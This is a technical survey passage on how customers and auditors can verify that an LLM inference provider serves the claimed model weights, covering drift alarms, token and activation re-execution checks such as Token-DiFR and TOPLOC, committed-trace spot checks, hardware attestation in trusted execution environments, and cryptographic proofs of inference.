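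New weights, quantization, an added system prompt and a move to different hardware can all cause an alarm. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a Kimi K2 endpoint hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The weights may not have changed.

Some endpoints are too unstable for an alarm to be informative. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint triggered an alarm, while checks of Moonshot AI's own endpoint triggered none. DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated its endpoint every few hours, but spreading requests over servers with different hardware or settings could produce the same pattern.

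The data sometimes narrow down the cause of a change. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back. On a Crusoe endpoint, a different token became the most likely one.

The lack of an alarm is also limited evidence that nothing changed. A one-token test can miss a provider that shortens its answers at busy hours, since the first token may stay the same. It can also miss a change that affects only some requests. One of the 2025 bugs in Claude affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak. If 16% of requests reached a server that always answered "yes" to a tied prompt, the overall share of "yes" would rise only from 50% to 58%, which 15 answers would rarely reveal. Logprobs are more useful here because a single affected request can stand out if the auditor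 checks each response as well as the average.

A provider could also recognize the repeated one-token requests and keep answering them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk causing visible inconsistencies elsewhere and hurting the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

### Following up an alarm

An auditor can look for the cause of an alarm in five steps:

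1. **Repeat the test.** New samples a few hours later and over the next few days show whether the change lasts. A temporary fault or a replacement server may disappear, whereas a new version normally stays.
2. **Compare regions, accounts and hosts.** A change in only one region suggests a migration or a local fault. If every region changes at about the same time, a new version or a new system prompt is more likely.
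3. **Check the input.** If the API now bills more input tokens for the same prompt, the provider may have added hidden instructions or changed the tokenizer.
4. **Measure the effect.** A larger equality test, or a set of tasks from the customer's own work, shows whether the change matters in practice. For an open-weight model, the auditor can also compare the endpoint with the published weights.
5. **Read the changelog and ask the provider.** A useful question includes the time of the change, the prompts and the results before and after.

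Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that eight of nine developers publish a changelog, but at most four describe changes in the behavior of individual versions. Six of the nine have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, so a company should check its contract before regular monitoring begins.

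## Re-running a provider's outputs with the claimed weights

An auditor who has the claimed model's weights can run the model on the exact text a provider returned and check, token by token, whether the model would have written it. This method, called re-execution, needs far less text than comparing samples and takes less compute than generating the text did.

### Why checking costs less than generating

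Because a model writes one token at a time, the processor has to read the weights from memory for each one. With a 140-gigabyte model, writing 1,000 tokens for a single user means reading 140 terabytes. The auditor already has all 1,000 tokens, so the model can process them in a single pass, which reads the weights once and gives the model's scores at every position.

The saving in practice is much smaller than a thousandfold, because checking takes about as much arithmetic as generation and a busy server spreads each reading of the weights over many customers' requests. According to *DiFR*, such a pass is three to five times as fast as generation. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims that checking takes only about 1% as much compute as inference. However, its formula sets this ratio equal to the prompt's share of all the tokens, which is 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long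 as the prompt. The formula also leaves out the compute needed to process the answer.

The auditor needs four things:

- the weights, at the precision the provider claims;
- the complete prompt, including the chat template and any hidden system prompt;
- the sampling settings;
- the sampling code and the random seed, unless the temperature is 0.

Customers of closed models lack most of these, but the developer has them all, so it can check its own servers. An evaluator or regulator could do the same if the developer gave it access to the weights and the request logs. For open-weight models, anyone with enough computing power can run the check.

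### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, uses a property of the sampling software in vLLM and many other serving programs. The software draws a random number g_v for every token v in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total

z_v = s_v + T · g_v

where s_v is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. A verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so any difference between its totals and the provider's must come from the model's scores.

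The check has four steps:

1. Run the claimed weights on the prompt and the returned answer in one pass.
2. Recreate the random numbers from the seed and compute the totals at each position.
3. Subtract the returned token's total from the highest total. The result is 0 if the verifier would have picked the same token.
4. Cap very large gaps, average the gaps over all tokens, and compare the average with those of honest runs.

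Suppose the model is choosing among three colors at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| red | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| green | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The verifier would pick "blue". If the provider returned "blue", the gap is 0. If it returned "red", the gap is 0.1, which rounding on a different GPU could explain. If it returned "green", the gap is 2.5, which is far too large for rounding to explain.

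A single mismatched token is weak evidence, so the average gap across all tokens matters more. In a hypothetical 300-token answer, if three tokens fall short by 0.1 each, the average gap is 0.001. If 24 tokens fall short by 0.5 each, it is 0.04. Measurements for Llama-3.1-8B were close to these figures. Honest runs matched the verifier's choice on 99% of tokens and had an average gap below 0.005, while the 4-bit version matched on 92% and had an average gap of 0.04.

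Re-running the outputs leaves a provider much less room to cheat than testing only whether the text looks typical. For example, an auditor without the seed could measure how improbable the answers are under the claimed model. A 4-bit version's answers are slightly too improbable, but the provider can hide this by lowering the temperature. In tests of this tactic, the improbability measure did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit weights. Even without such countermeasures, the improbability measure needed about five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, including quantization.

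The auditor can also apply Token-DiFR to ordinary requests later, using the logged text and seed. A provider that doesn't know which requests the auditor will check can't reserve the real model for test questions.

### How much text the test needs

The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens. The verifier used an NVIDIA H200. The honest runs used H200 or A100 GPUs, alone or in groups of four, so that the threshold would allow for ordinary numerical noise.

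Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was the hardest to check. The table gives the AUC (1 is perfect) for four changes to the model. One stores the cache of intermediate results at 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 | 1.000 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
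| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |

Token-DiFR needed about 1,000 tokens to reliably detect 4-bit weights and up to 10,000 to detect the 8-bit cache, with false alarms limited to 1%. A single long answer is therefore enough to detect 4-bit weights in most cases. Token-DiFR also detected 8-bit weights, which the MMD and rank tests often missed, within a few thousand tokens.

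The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B depend on which runs count as honest. When the researchers ran the unaltered model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, its average gap was 0.06, slightly more than the 4-bit version's 0.05. They left these runs out of the main analysis because they considered the difference too large to be harmless noise. An auditor who made the same choice could accuse an honest host of quantization just because it used different serving software. Changing the software made almost no difference for the two smaller models.

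Detection also depends on how the auditor combines the gaps. The researchers simulated a bug that ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked one of the two leading candidates at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average missed this bug, but a version that counted only the largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor can calculate several such statistics from the same pass with almost no extra computation, though each needs its own threshold.

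The experiments did not test a swap to a different model or speculative decoding. A swap should be easier to detect than quantization because more tokens would differ. To check outputs from speculative decoding, the verifier would need the small drafting model, and the host would have to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token.

### Five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B

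At temperature 0, the total has no random part, so the verifier only has to check whether each returned token had the highest score. Anyone with the weights can therefore test a public host without its cooperation. In November 2025, the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and checked about 500,000 tokens per host. For comparison, they measured the average gap for four local versions: one at 16 bits, one with 8-bit weights, one with an 8-bit cache and one with 4-bit weights.

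Groq's gap was between that of the 16-bit version and that of the version with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights, and its gap was close to the one measured for those weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had larger gaps. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers gave no specific explanation for Hyperbolic's result. None of the five results is good evidence of substitution, because a different prompt changes the scores even when the weights are correct.

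A dishonest host could also serve the real model only at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at other settings. To make this detectable, hosts would have to accept a seed from the customer and use sampling code the verifier can reproduce. vLLM already supports this, but a host with its own sampling code would need to publish it or offer a standard mode.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

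Tokens carry little information about the computation behind them, since a 4-bit model picks the same token as the original more than nine times out of ten. The model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes token scores, differ slightly even when the token is the same. If the provider sends some activations along with the answer, the verifier needs much less text to detect a substitution.

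The activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers, too many to send for every token. Activation-DiFR compresses them with a random projection. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same matrix P, which turns the full list a into a short one of, for example, 8 numbers. The provider sends f = P·a. The verifier runs the model on the same text, computes its own f′, and measures the distance between them:

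d = ‖f − f′‖

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so two lists that differ before compression usually still differ afterward. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, compared with about 300 for Token-DiFR. Detecting the 8-bit cache took 16 tokens. This method doesn't need the sampling seed, but the provider has to change its software to save and send the fingerprints.

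### TOPLOC

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found that rounding affects small activations most, so in *TOPLOC* they keep only the largest. When they recomputed the activations of one token in each of 2,000 answers, 99.5% of the 128 largest values kept the same exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its order of magnitude), compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer. Storing these values with their positions would take 6 bytes per value. TOPLOC instead stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with positions as x and values as y. For example, the points (1, 3) and (2, 5) determine the line y = 2x + 1, so anyone who knows the positions 1 and 2 can recover the values 3 and 5 from the coefficients 2 and 1. Similarly, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients.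 The calculation uses whole numbers with a fixed modulus, so it adds no rounding errors. At 2 bytes per coefficient, plus 2 bytes for a number that encodes the positions, the record takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the complete activations for 32 tokens.

The verifier runs the claimed model on the finished text, finds the 128 largest values, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. For 16-bit models, the check passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits differ only slightly on average. If the provider used another model, most of the positions differ, and the polynomial returns meaningless values at those positions.

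In the tests, honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while a different model produced at least 125. Hidden system prompts were also easy to detect, and even a short one telling the model to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches. The check distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit computation and made no errors in either direction. Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same results, so the perfect accuracy partly reflects that choice. But the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that the thresholds could have been somewhat different without changing the outcome.

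The margin is much smaller for the changes a cautious host would make. In preliminary tests, 8-bit computation was hard to tell from 16-bit unless the provider and verifier used the same hardware and attention software. Light fine-tuning and minor prompt edits are also hard to detect. *DiFR* attributes TOPLOC's weakness on quantization to its use of one threshold for all models. With thresholds fitted to each case, TOPLOC's fingerprints did detect 4-bit weights from a few tokens, but they needed more data than Activation-DiFR for the same accuracy. Detecting an 8-bit cache in Llama-3.1-8B with an AUC of 0.999 took 0.63 bytes per token with TOPLOC and 0.31 with Activation-DiFR.

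### Text from one model, fingerprints from another

Neither kind of activation fingerprint proves that the claimed model wrote the text. A provider can generate an answer with a small model, run the large model over it once, and send the large model's activations. The verifier's recomputation will match perfectly. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this.

Such a provider would still need enough memory to load the large model, but it could save computation. *DiFR* argues that it would save neither, although the paper's own estimate of a three- to fivefold speed advantage implies that the extra pass takes only a fifth to a third as much computation as generation. If the pass takes a quarter and the small model a tenth, the provider uses 35% of the computation that honest service would require. Token-DiFR would expose this provider because the small model's tokens would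 often differ from those the large model would pick with the same seed. An auditor who wants to check both the computation and the choice of tokens therefore needs both methods.

SVIP, a method from 2024, verifies results without running the full model. A trusted party trains a small proxy model that takes the provider's final activations and predicts a label derived from the customer's input. If the activations come from another model, the prediction should be wrong. In Ong and colleagues' comparison, SVIP took 5.6 milliseconds to validate a result, compared with 81 for TOPLOC, but it accepted 3% of dishonest results and rejected 4.4% of honest ones. Each claimed model also needs its own proxy. The input includes a customer's secret, and because a provider could pose as a customer to learn such secrets, the trusted party has to keep replacing them.

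### Opening a few entries of a committed computation

A customer without a GPU can't run a large model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets such a customer check a small random part of the computation instead. The protocol uses Merkle trees, which repeatedly hash a long list of values into one short commitment. The provider can later open any entry by revealing it with a few hashes that prove it was in the original list.

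1. Someone the customer trusts publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The provider runs the model and sends the answer with a commitment to the trace, the list of all activations.
3. The customer replies with a random challenge. It selects one neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. For each selected neuron, the provider opens the activation, the activations of all the neurons feeding into it, and the weights between them.
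5. The customer checks that these numbers are consistent:

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij · a_i)

Here a_j is the selected neuron's activation, the a_i are its inputs, the w_ij are the weights, and φ is the model's fixed activation function.

The path has to start at the output because similar models differ little in their early layers, so checking one randomly chosen neuron would often miss a substitution.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same computer, an existing system took 388 seconds to produce a full zero-knowledge proof and 2.36 seconds to verify it. The opened values take up about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the zero-knowledge proof, and they reveal some of the model's weights and activations.

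The method is fast because it replaces proof of every step with a statistical assumption called trace separation. Under this assumption, two models with clearly different outputs also have different activations in so many places that a random path will almost certainly cross some of them. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and found that the average discrepancy grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. This supports the assumption for that pair, but a 4-bit copy of the same model could differ much less, and the customer also has to allow for rounding differences.

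The assumption covers a provider that runs another model and commits to its real activations. A provider could instead forge a trace. The researchers tried this by adjusting the activations step by step to fit the claimed model, and all of the roughly 3.5 million path checks showed a clear discrepancy. But they have no general proof against forgery. If a provider alters a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, checking one path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting the change, and the customer would need to check about 2,800 paths for an even chance.

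Low coverage is a problem for any method that checks only a sample. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, commit to the values between them, and produce cryptographic proofs for the first chunk, the last and three chosen at random from the rest. If exactly one of the 161 chunks between the first and last is false, an audit finds it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. If every audited run has one such false chunk, the chance of detection reaches 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160.

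The challenge must also come from outside the provider. If software derives it from the provider's commitment, the provider can fabricate a value, see which chunks the challenge selects, and try again until the sample misses the false chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small model.

Other designs use commitments in different ways:

- Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, commit to activations in a form that keeps their arrangement by layer and position, and choose the layers that matter most to the output for checking. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and verification took 0.12% as long as inference, without a GPU.
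- *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) deals with a provider that serves one model to customers and answers the auditor's questions with another. The provider has to commit to a summary of the model's internal features before it learns what the auditor will ask. This doesn't prove honest execution, but it is meant to ensure that a provider that escapes detection pays as much for computing as an honest one.

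### Several parties that re-run the same request

A customer can also pay more than one party to run the same request. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol with two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, the servers compare their committed traces at the halfway point. If the traces match there, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this narrows a dispute over a million steps to a single step in about 20 rounds, and the customer needs to check only that step. If both servers run the same wrong model, no dispute arises and the customer doesn't detect the substitution.

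Two honest servers must also get identical results, or the protocol will flag one of them as dishonest because of a rounding difference. Alves and colleagues therefore settle disputes by having independent parties repeat the request in their bit-exact environment.

VeriLLM tolerates rounding differences but makes a stronger assumption about honesty. It assigns each request to one provider and a random committee of verifiers, all of whom have put down a deposit. Because most providers are honest, a lazy verifier could approve every answer without checking. To prevent this, each verifier commits to its own recomputed activations and must then reveal a random selection of them. A verifier whose values are too far from the provider's loses its deposit.

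Dishonest verifiers can still form a majority on a committee by chance. If 30% of a large network is dishonest, this happens in about 16% of five-member committees. A provider that such a committee rejects can ask for a second one. Wang and colleagues use game theory to argue that this single appeal is enough to make honest voting the best strategy, provided that most verifiers in the network are honest.

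Every party that re-runs a request needs the weights and the full prompt. The law firm would therefore have to show the confidential contract to several companies instead of one.

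## Hardware attestation of the model that was loaded

Hardware attestation could let the law firm check which model handles its contract without showing the contract to a second company. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The processor signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software loaded in the TEE. The firm checks this report before sending the contract.

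The check compares hashes, which are short numbers computed from files. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so the check detects an 8-bit copy of a model as easily as a completely different model. Tests of a model's text output often miss such copies. But a standard attestation identifies only software, so it covers the model's weights only if that software hashes them.

### The chain from the processor to the customer

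A complete check has seven steps:

1. **The processor isolates a virtual machine.** Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The host system never holds the keys.
2. **The processor measures the software at launch.** It hashes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the startup settings.
3. **The graphics card reports its own state.** An NVIDIA GPU in confidential computing mode produces a separate signed report. The fields in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the driver and firmware versions and whether the card's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values.
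4. **The server code hashes the weights.**
5. **The processor signs a report** that includes the weight hash or leads to it.
6. **The client checks the report.** It verifies the signatures, looks for a fresh random number that it chose itself, and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
7. **The client sends its request over a channel bound to the report.**

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write a basic attestation as

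σ = Sign_k(Hash(code), nonce)

where k is a secret key protected by the hardware and the nonce is the client's random number. A provider can't reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong nonce.

The bound channel stops a provider from forwarding a genuine report from one machine and answering the request on another. The software inside the TEE generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key in the report. If the client encrypts its request with that public key, only the attested machine can read it.

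The client also has to know that the GPU belongs to the same machine. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a commercial service for attested inference in which the startup software checks each GPU's report and stops the machine from starting if a check fails. Because the processor has measured that software, a client that verifies the processor's report indirectly verifies the GPUs too. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft internet standard for machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, has a verifier combine the evidence from all the components so that nobody can replace one unnoticed.

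### Adding the weights to the report

The server loads the weights from disk after the machine has started, so the launch measurement does not cover them, as Tinfoil (2026) explains. A host could run a genuine copy of vLLM in a TEE, load a model with 8 billion weights in place of one with 70 billion, and still produce a valid attestation report.

One solution is for the server program to hash the weight files and add the result to the report. Cai and colleagues proposed a design of this kind. As *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains, a customer can believe the hash because the processor has measured the server code, and anyone can read that code to see that it hashes the weights it loads.

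Tinfoil instead puts the expected hash in the startup configuration, which the processor's measurement covers. Its tool, Modelwrap, divides the weight files into blocks of 4 kilobytes, which gives about 34 million blocks for a 140-gigabyte model. It combines the blocks' hashes in a Merkle tree, 128 at a time, until a single 32-byte root hash remains. The hashes take up about 0.8% as much space as the weights.

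When vLLM reads a block, the Linux kernel hashes it and checks the result against the root hash. If the block doesn't match, vLLM gets an error instead of the data. Tinfoil checks every read because a dishonest host could pass a single check at the start and then alter the disk. The checks make loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but they don't slow the model down once it is in GPU memory.

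Hardware attestation also addresses partial substitution. If the measured software can load only the claimed model's weights and cannot forward requests elsewhere, every request sent to that machine reaches the claimed model.

The rest of the served configuration, such as the system prompt and the reasoning setting, can still vary unless the measured code or startup configuration fixes it too.

### What a valid report leaves open

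The client needs an expected hash to compare with the one in the attestation report. For an open-weight model, anyone can download the published files and compute it. Modelwrap packages a specific model version from Hugging Face reproducibly, so two people who run it on the same version get the same root hash. The hash depends on the exact files, so repackaging them would change it even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

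For a closed model, the hash has to come from someone with the weights. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one hash. Customers would then know the weights had not changed as long as the hash stayed the same, and could detect a silent update immediately. But they couldn't tell from the hash whether the first version was the advertised one. If the developer published the hash of its official version, customers could at least check whether a partner cloud runs the same files.

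Secret server code creates a similar problem, because it could put the right hash in the attestation report and then answer with another model. Imamura points out that a customer who can't inspect the code learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

Imamura proposes using two more TEEs, both running public software, so that a developer can prove audit results about a program without publishing its code. One compiles the secret source code and signs a certificate that links its hash to the hash of the compiled program. The other runs automated audits on the same source code and signs the results. A customer can then check that the running program was compiled from the audited code. The same method could certify a model's score on a safety benchmark, but so far Imamura has built only a prototype that scans a Python script for security flaws and certifies the result.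 A developer could also run many audits and show customers only the favorable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify the audits they require.

A gateway adds another machine to verify. If only the gateway has a valid report, the customer knows which software forwarded the request but not which model answered it. This would still be useful for closed models, because a reseller could run public, measured code that sends requests only to the developer's official API. The report would then rule out a swap by the reseller, though not by the developer.

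### Services on the market

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., August 2026), a survey, lists NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes among the companies that offer inference in TEEs, and mentions a preview service on Azure. Anthropic has described a design in its *Confidential Inference Paper*, but the survey does not include it among the services in production. The companies' own documents show that what customers can check differs considerably from one company to another.

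**Tinfoil** gives customers software that sends data only if the attestation check succeeds. This software verifies a router, which runs in its own TEE, and the router verifies the machine that runs the model. Tinfoil publishes the code, and a public log that nobody can rewrite records the expected measurements. Tinfoil notes that the log shows which program its build system produced, but not that the program matches the published source code. An auditor can confirm the match by rebuilding the program.

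The router's measured code links each model name to a public repository, and the router accepts that repository's latest release. Tinfoil could therefore change a model's weights by publishing a new release, and customers' software would keep working. The change would leave a public record, and the router lists the current release of every model, but a customer who has tested one release would have to check that list to notice a change.

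**Phala** sells access to models through a gateway. It says that its attestation report describes the gateway and that the evidence about the models behind it varies by provider. According to Phala's *Attestation report*, one of the addresses that now return the gateway's attestation returned the model's own in earlier versions of the interface. A customer using an old program could therefore be checking the gateway instead of the model. Phala also advises customers to get the list of approved software hashes from an independent source instead of relying on what the service reports about its own origins.

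Phala's gateway also signs receipts for its answers. An ordinary encrypted web connection protects an answer in transit but does not sign it, so a customer can't later prove to a court or regulator where the text came from. A signed receipt can serve as that proof if the customer also keeps the attestation for the signing key.

**Cohere** develops its own models and offers a program that customers run themselves. According to Cohere, the program checks the evidence from the processor and the GPU at the start of every session and refuses the connection if anything is wrong. If Cohere keeps a model's weights private, customers still depend on Cohere for the expected hash.

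**NEAR AI** uses Intel's TDX with NVIDIA GPUs, along with Intel's verification service. Its *Confidential Inference Cloud* advertises a report "binding the exact model and code that ran". NEAR AI names Venice and the browser company Brave among its users.

A customer's own software can weaken the check. One program for connecting to Venice, *venice-e2ee-proxy 0.1.0*, omits the list of expected measurements by design. It requests fresh evidence and checks the keys, but without that list it can't verify which software is running, let alone which model.

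### The cost in speed

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's calculations. It slows communication, because the hardware has to encrypt data and commands that pass between the processor and the GPU, and traffic between GPUs. The loss therefore depends heavily on the software and the workload, as these measurements show:

| Source | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
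| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama-3-8B | 1 request | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama-3-8B | 64 requests | 2.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 64 requests | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
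| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

The B200 belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's generation. Its figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same machine, once with confidential computing on and once with it off. They work at Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low overhead figures, but they also published the poor results.

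Their measurements explain why the losses vary so much. Every command that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM with eight requests at once, each step took about 185 commands, which adds

185 · 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

The measured time per step rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. Larger batches spread this delay over more requests, which would also explain why Cai and colleagues measured a much smaller loss at 64 requests than at one. A host can avoid most of the delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a group.

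The 38.9% loss has a different cause. Normally, the GPU starts its next step while the last token is still on its way back to the CPU. In confidential mode, the standard version of SGLang made the GPU wait for the token to arrive. Asad and Grunseid's patch moves the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all of the loss on a single GPU.

When a model runs on several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them slows it most while it processes the prompt, so short answers are affected more than long ones. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the performance loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput.

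Customers may notice a longer delay before the first token. On the H100, Cai and colleagues found that this delay rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with one request and from 68 to 79 milliseconds with 64 requests.

*Confidential LLM Inference*, an older study by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), found throughput losses of 4% to 8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. They also ran Llama 2 on Intel processors without a GPU. On one processor, throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%. With two processors, Intel's TDX had an overhead of 12% to 24%, partly because the hardware has to encrypt the traffic between them.

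Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed for attestation or for starting the virtual machine, and they used only one server. Hosts use direct transfers between a GPU and the network card to spread a model's work over several servers, but confidential mode blocks these transfers. None of these studies measured the resulting overhead for a developer serving a very large model.

A loss of a few percent is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a host that can fit its model on one server and patch its software. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the larger barrier, because providers need suitable hardware and must agree to offer attestation.

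### Trust in the chip maker

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the companies that make the hardware. Allen and colleagues warn that a customer can't rule out a hidden back door, or a chip maker that cooperates with a spy agency to issue valid reports for fake machines. Outsiders can inspect only part of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that the GPU's kernel module was the only open-source component, and the workings of some of the others had to be inferred. NVIDIA also publishes the reference values for its own drivers and firmware, according to a page by the IETF, the internet standards body.

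Companies disagree about how much an outside verifier helps. Intel describes a system with two independent verifiers, its own service for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU. The provider doesn't run the check, but each chip maker still vouches for its own product. Tinfoil argues that relying on an outside attestation service defeats the purpose of verification. Its software runs on the customer's computer and checks the processor's signatures there, though this check still relies on the chip maker's root certificate.

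For model substitution, trusting the chip maker seems reasonable in most cases. A chip maker that helped a host save money on inference would risk its reputation and gain little. A customer who can't accept this trust would need a cryptographic proof, which requires no trusted hardware but takes far more computation to produce.

Software flaws are a more ordinary risk. Allen and colleagues describe a processor bug that let attackers forge attestations without physical access to the machine. Chip makers respond by issuing updates and revoking trust in the affected versions, so a client has to check for revocations as well as valid signatures.

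### Physical access and unsupported hardware

Researchers have broken these protections with physical access to the machine. According to Allen and colleagues, vendors hold that TEEs protect against software attacks, and that whoever runs the data center must keep attackers away from the hardware. Intel acknowledges in its documentation that it gave up some protection against physical attacks in its server chips to protect much more memory at a low cost.

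This exclusion matters more for model substitution than for many other uses of TEEs, because the suspected provider may own the machine. Imamura proposes having a neutral third party, such as a large cloud company, run the hardware, since a provider that rents its machines can't easily tamper with them. Allen and colleagues also mention recent work that ties an attestation to a particular registered machine in a secured data center. Without such evidence, a valid report from a provider that owns its hardware protects well against careless or casual substitution, but less well against a provider willing to attack its own machines.

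Many accelerators don't support this kind of attestation. NVIDIA's confidential mode covers the H100, the H200 and the Blackwell generation, and NVIDIA plans to include the coming Vera Rubin chips. For GPUs without this mode, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes a method in which an unmodified GPU performs the attention calculations, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and software in a processor's TEE checks the results before using them. The method does not aim to keep the prompt secret, so the law firm's host could still read the contract.

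A host can also run a model without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that small Llama 2 models on a single protected Intel processor produced tokens faster than people usually read. The version with 70 billion weights needed two processors and was slower than reading speed.

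## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check which weights produced an answer without holding those weights or trusting a chip maker. Such proofs can expose a single altered number in the computation, but producing one takes far more computation than answering the request. Systems published in late 2026 have reduced this overhead enough for occasional checks on large models.

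### One request, from commitment to check

Suppose the law firm asks a provider about one clause of its contract:

1. **Commitment.** Before the firm sends anything, the provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes one exact set of weights.
2. **Answer.** The firm sends its prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns the text.
3. **Proof.** The provider computes a proof that it knows weights matching the commitment, and that running the model with those weights on this prompt gives this answer.
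4. **Verification.** The firm's software takes the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof, and accepts or rejects. It needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

The proof does not show which machine produced the text. If a small model happened to produce exactly what the committed model would have, the provider could still prove the answer, but would first have to run the committed model too.

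A good proof system has three properties. Completeness means an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a dishonest provider has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. In a statistical test, a completeness failure would be a false alarm, and a soundness failure would be a missed substitution. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so the weights stay secret. A zkSNARK is a short proof that has all three properties and can be sent as a single message.

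### How a short check covers a long computation

The firm can't repeat billions of multiplications, so the proof system turns lists of numbers into polynomials and compares them at random points. Take a list with two numbers, 3 and 5. The polynomial

f(r) = 3 + 2r

encodes both, because f(0) = 3 and f(1) = 5. If the provider changes the 5 to a 6, the polynomial becomes 3 + 3r. The two polynomials agree only at r = 0, so a verifier that picks r at random from a huge set will almost certainly notice the change. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that picks from about 2^124 possible values.

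Longer lists need polynomials with more variables, but the principle is the same. The sumcheck protocol uses this principle to reduce a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about a few values at random points. For other operations, such as the exponentials in attention, the provider looks up values in a fixed table and proves that every value it used is in the table. Together, these proofs cover the entire computation, whereas opening a few random entries of a committed computation would usually miss one altered neuron.

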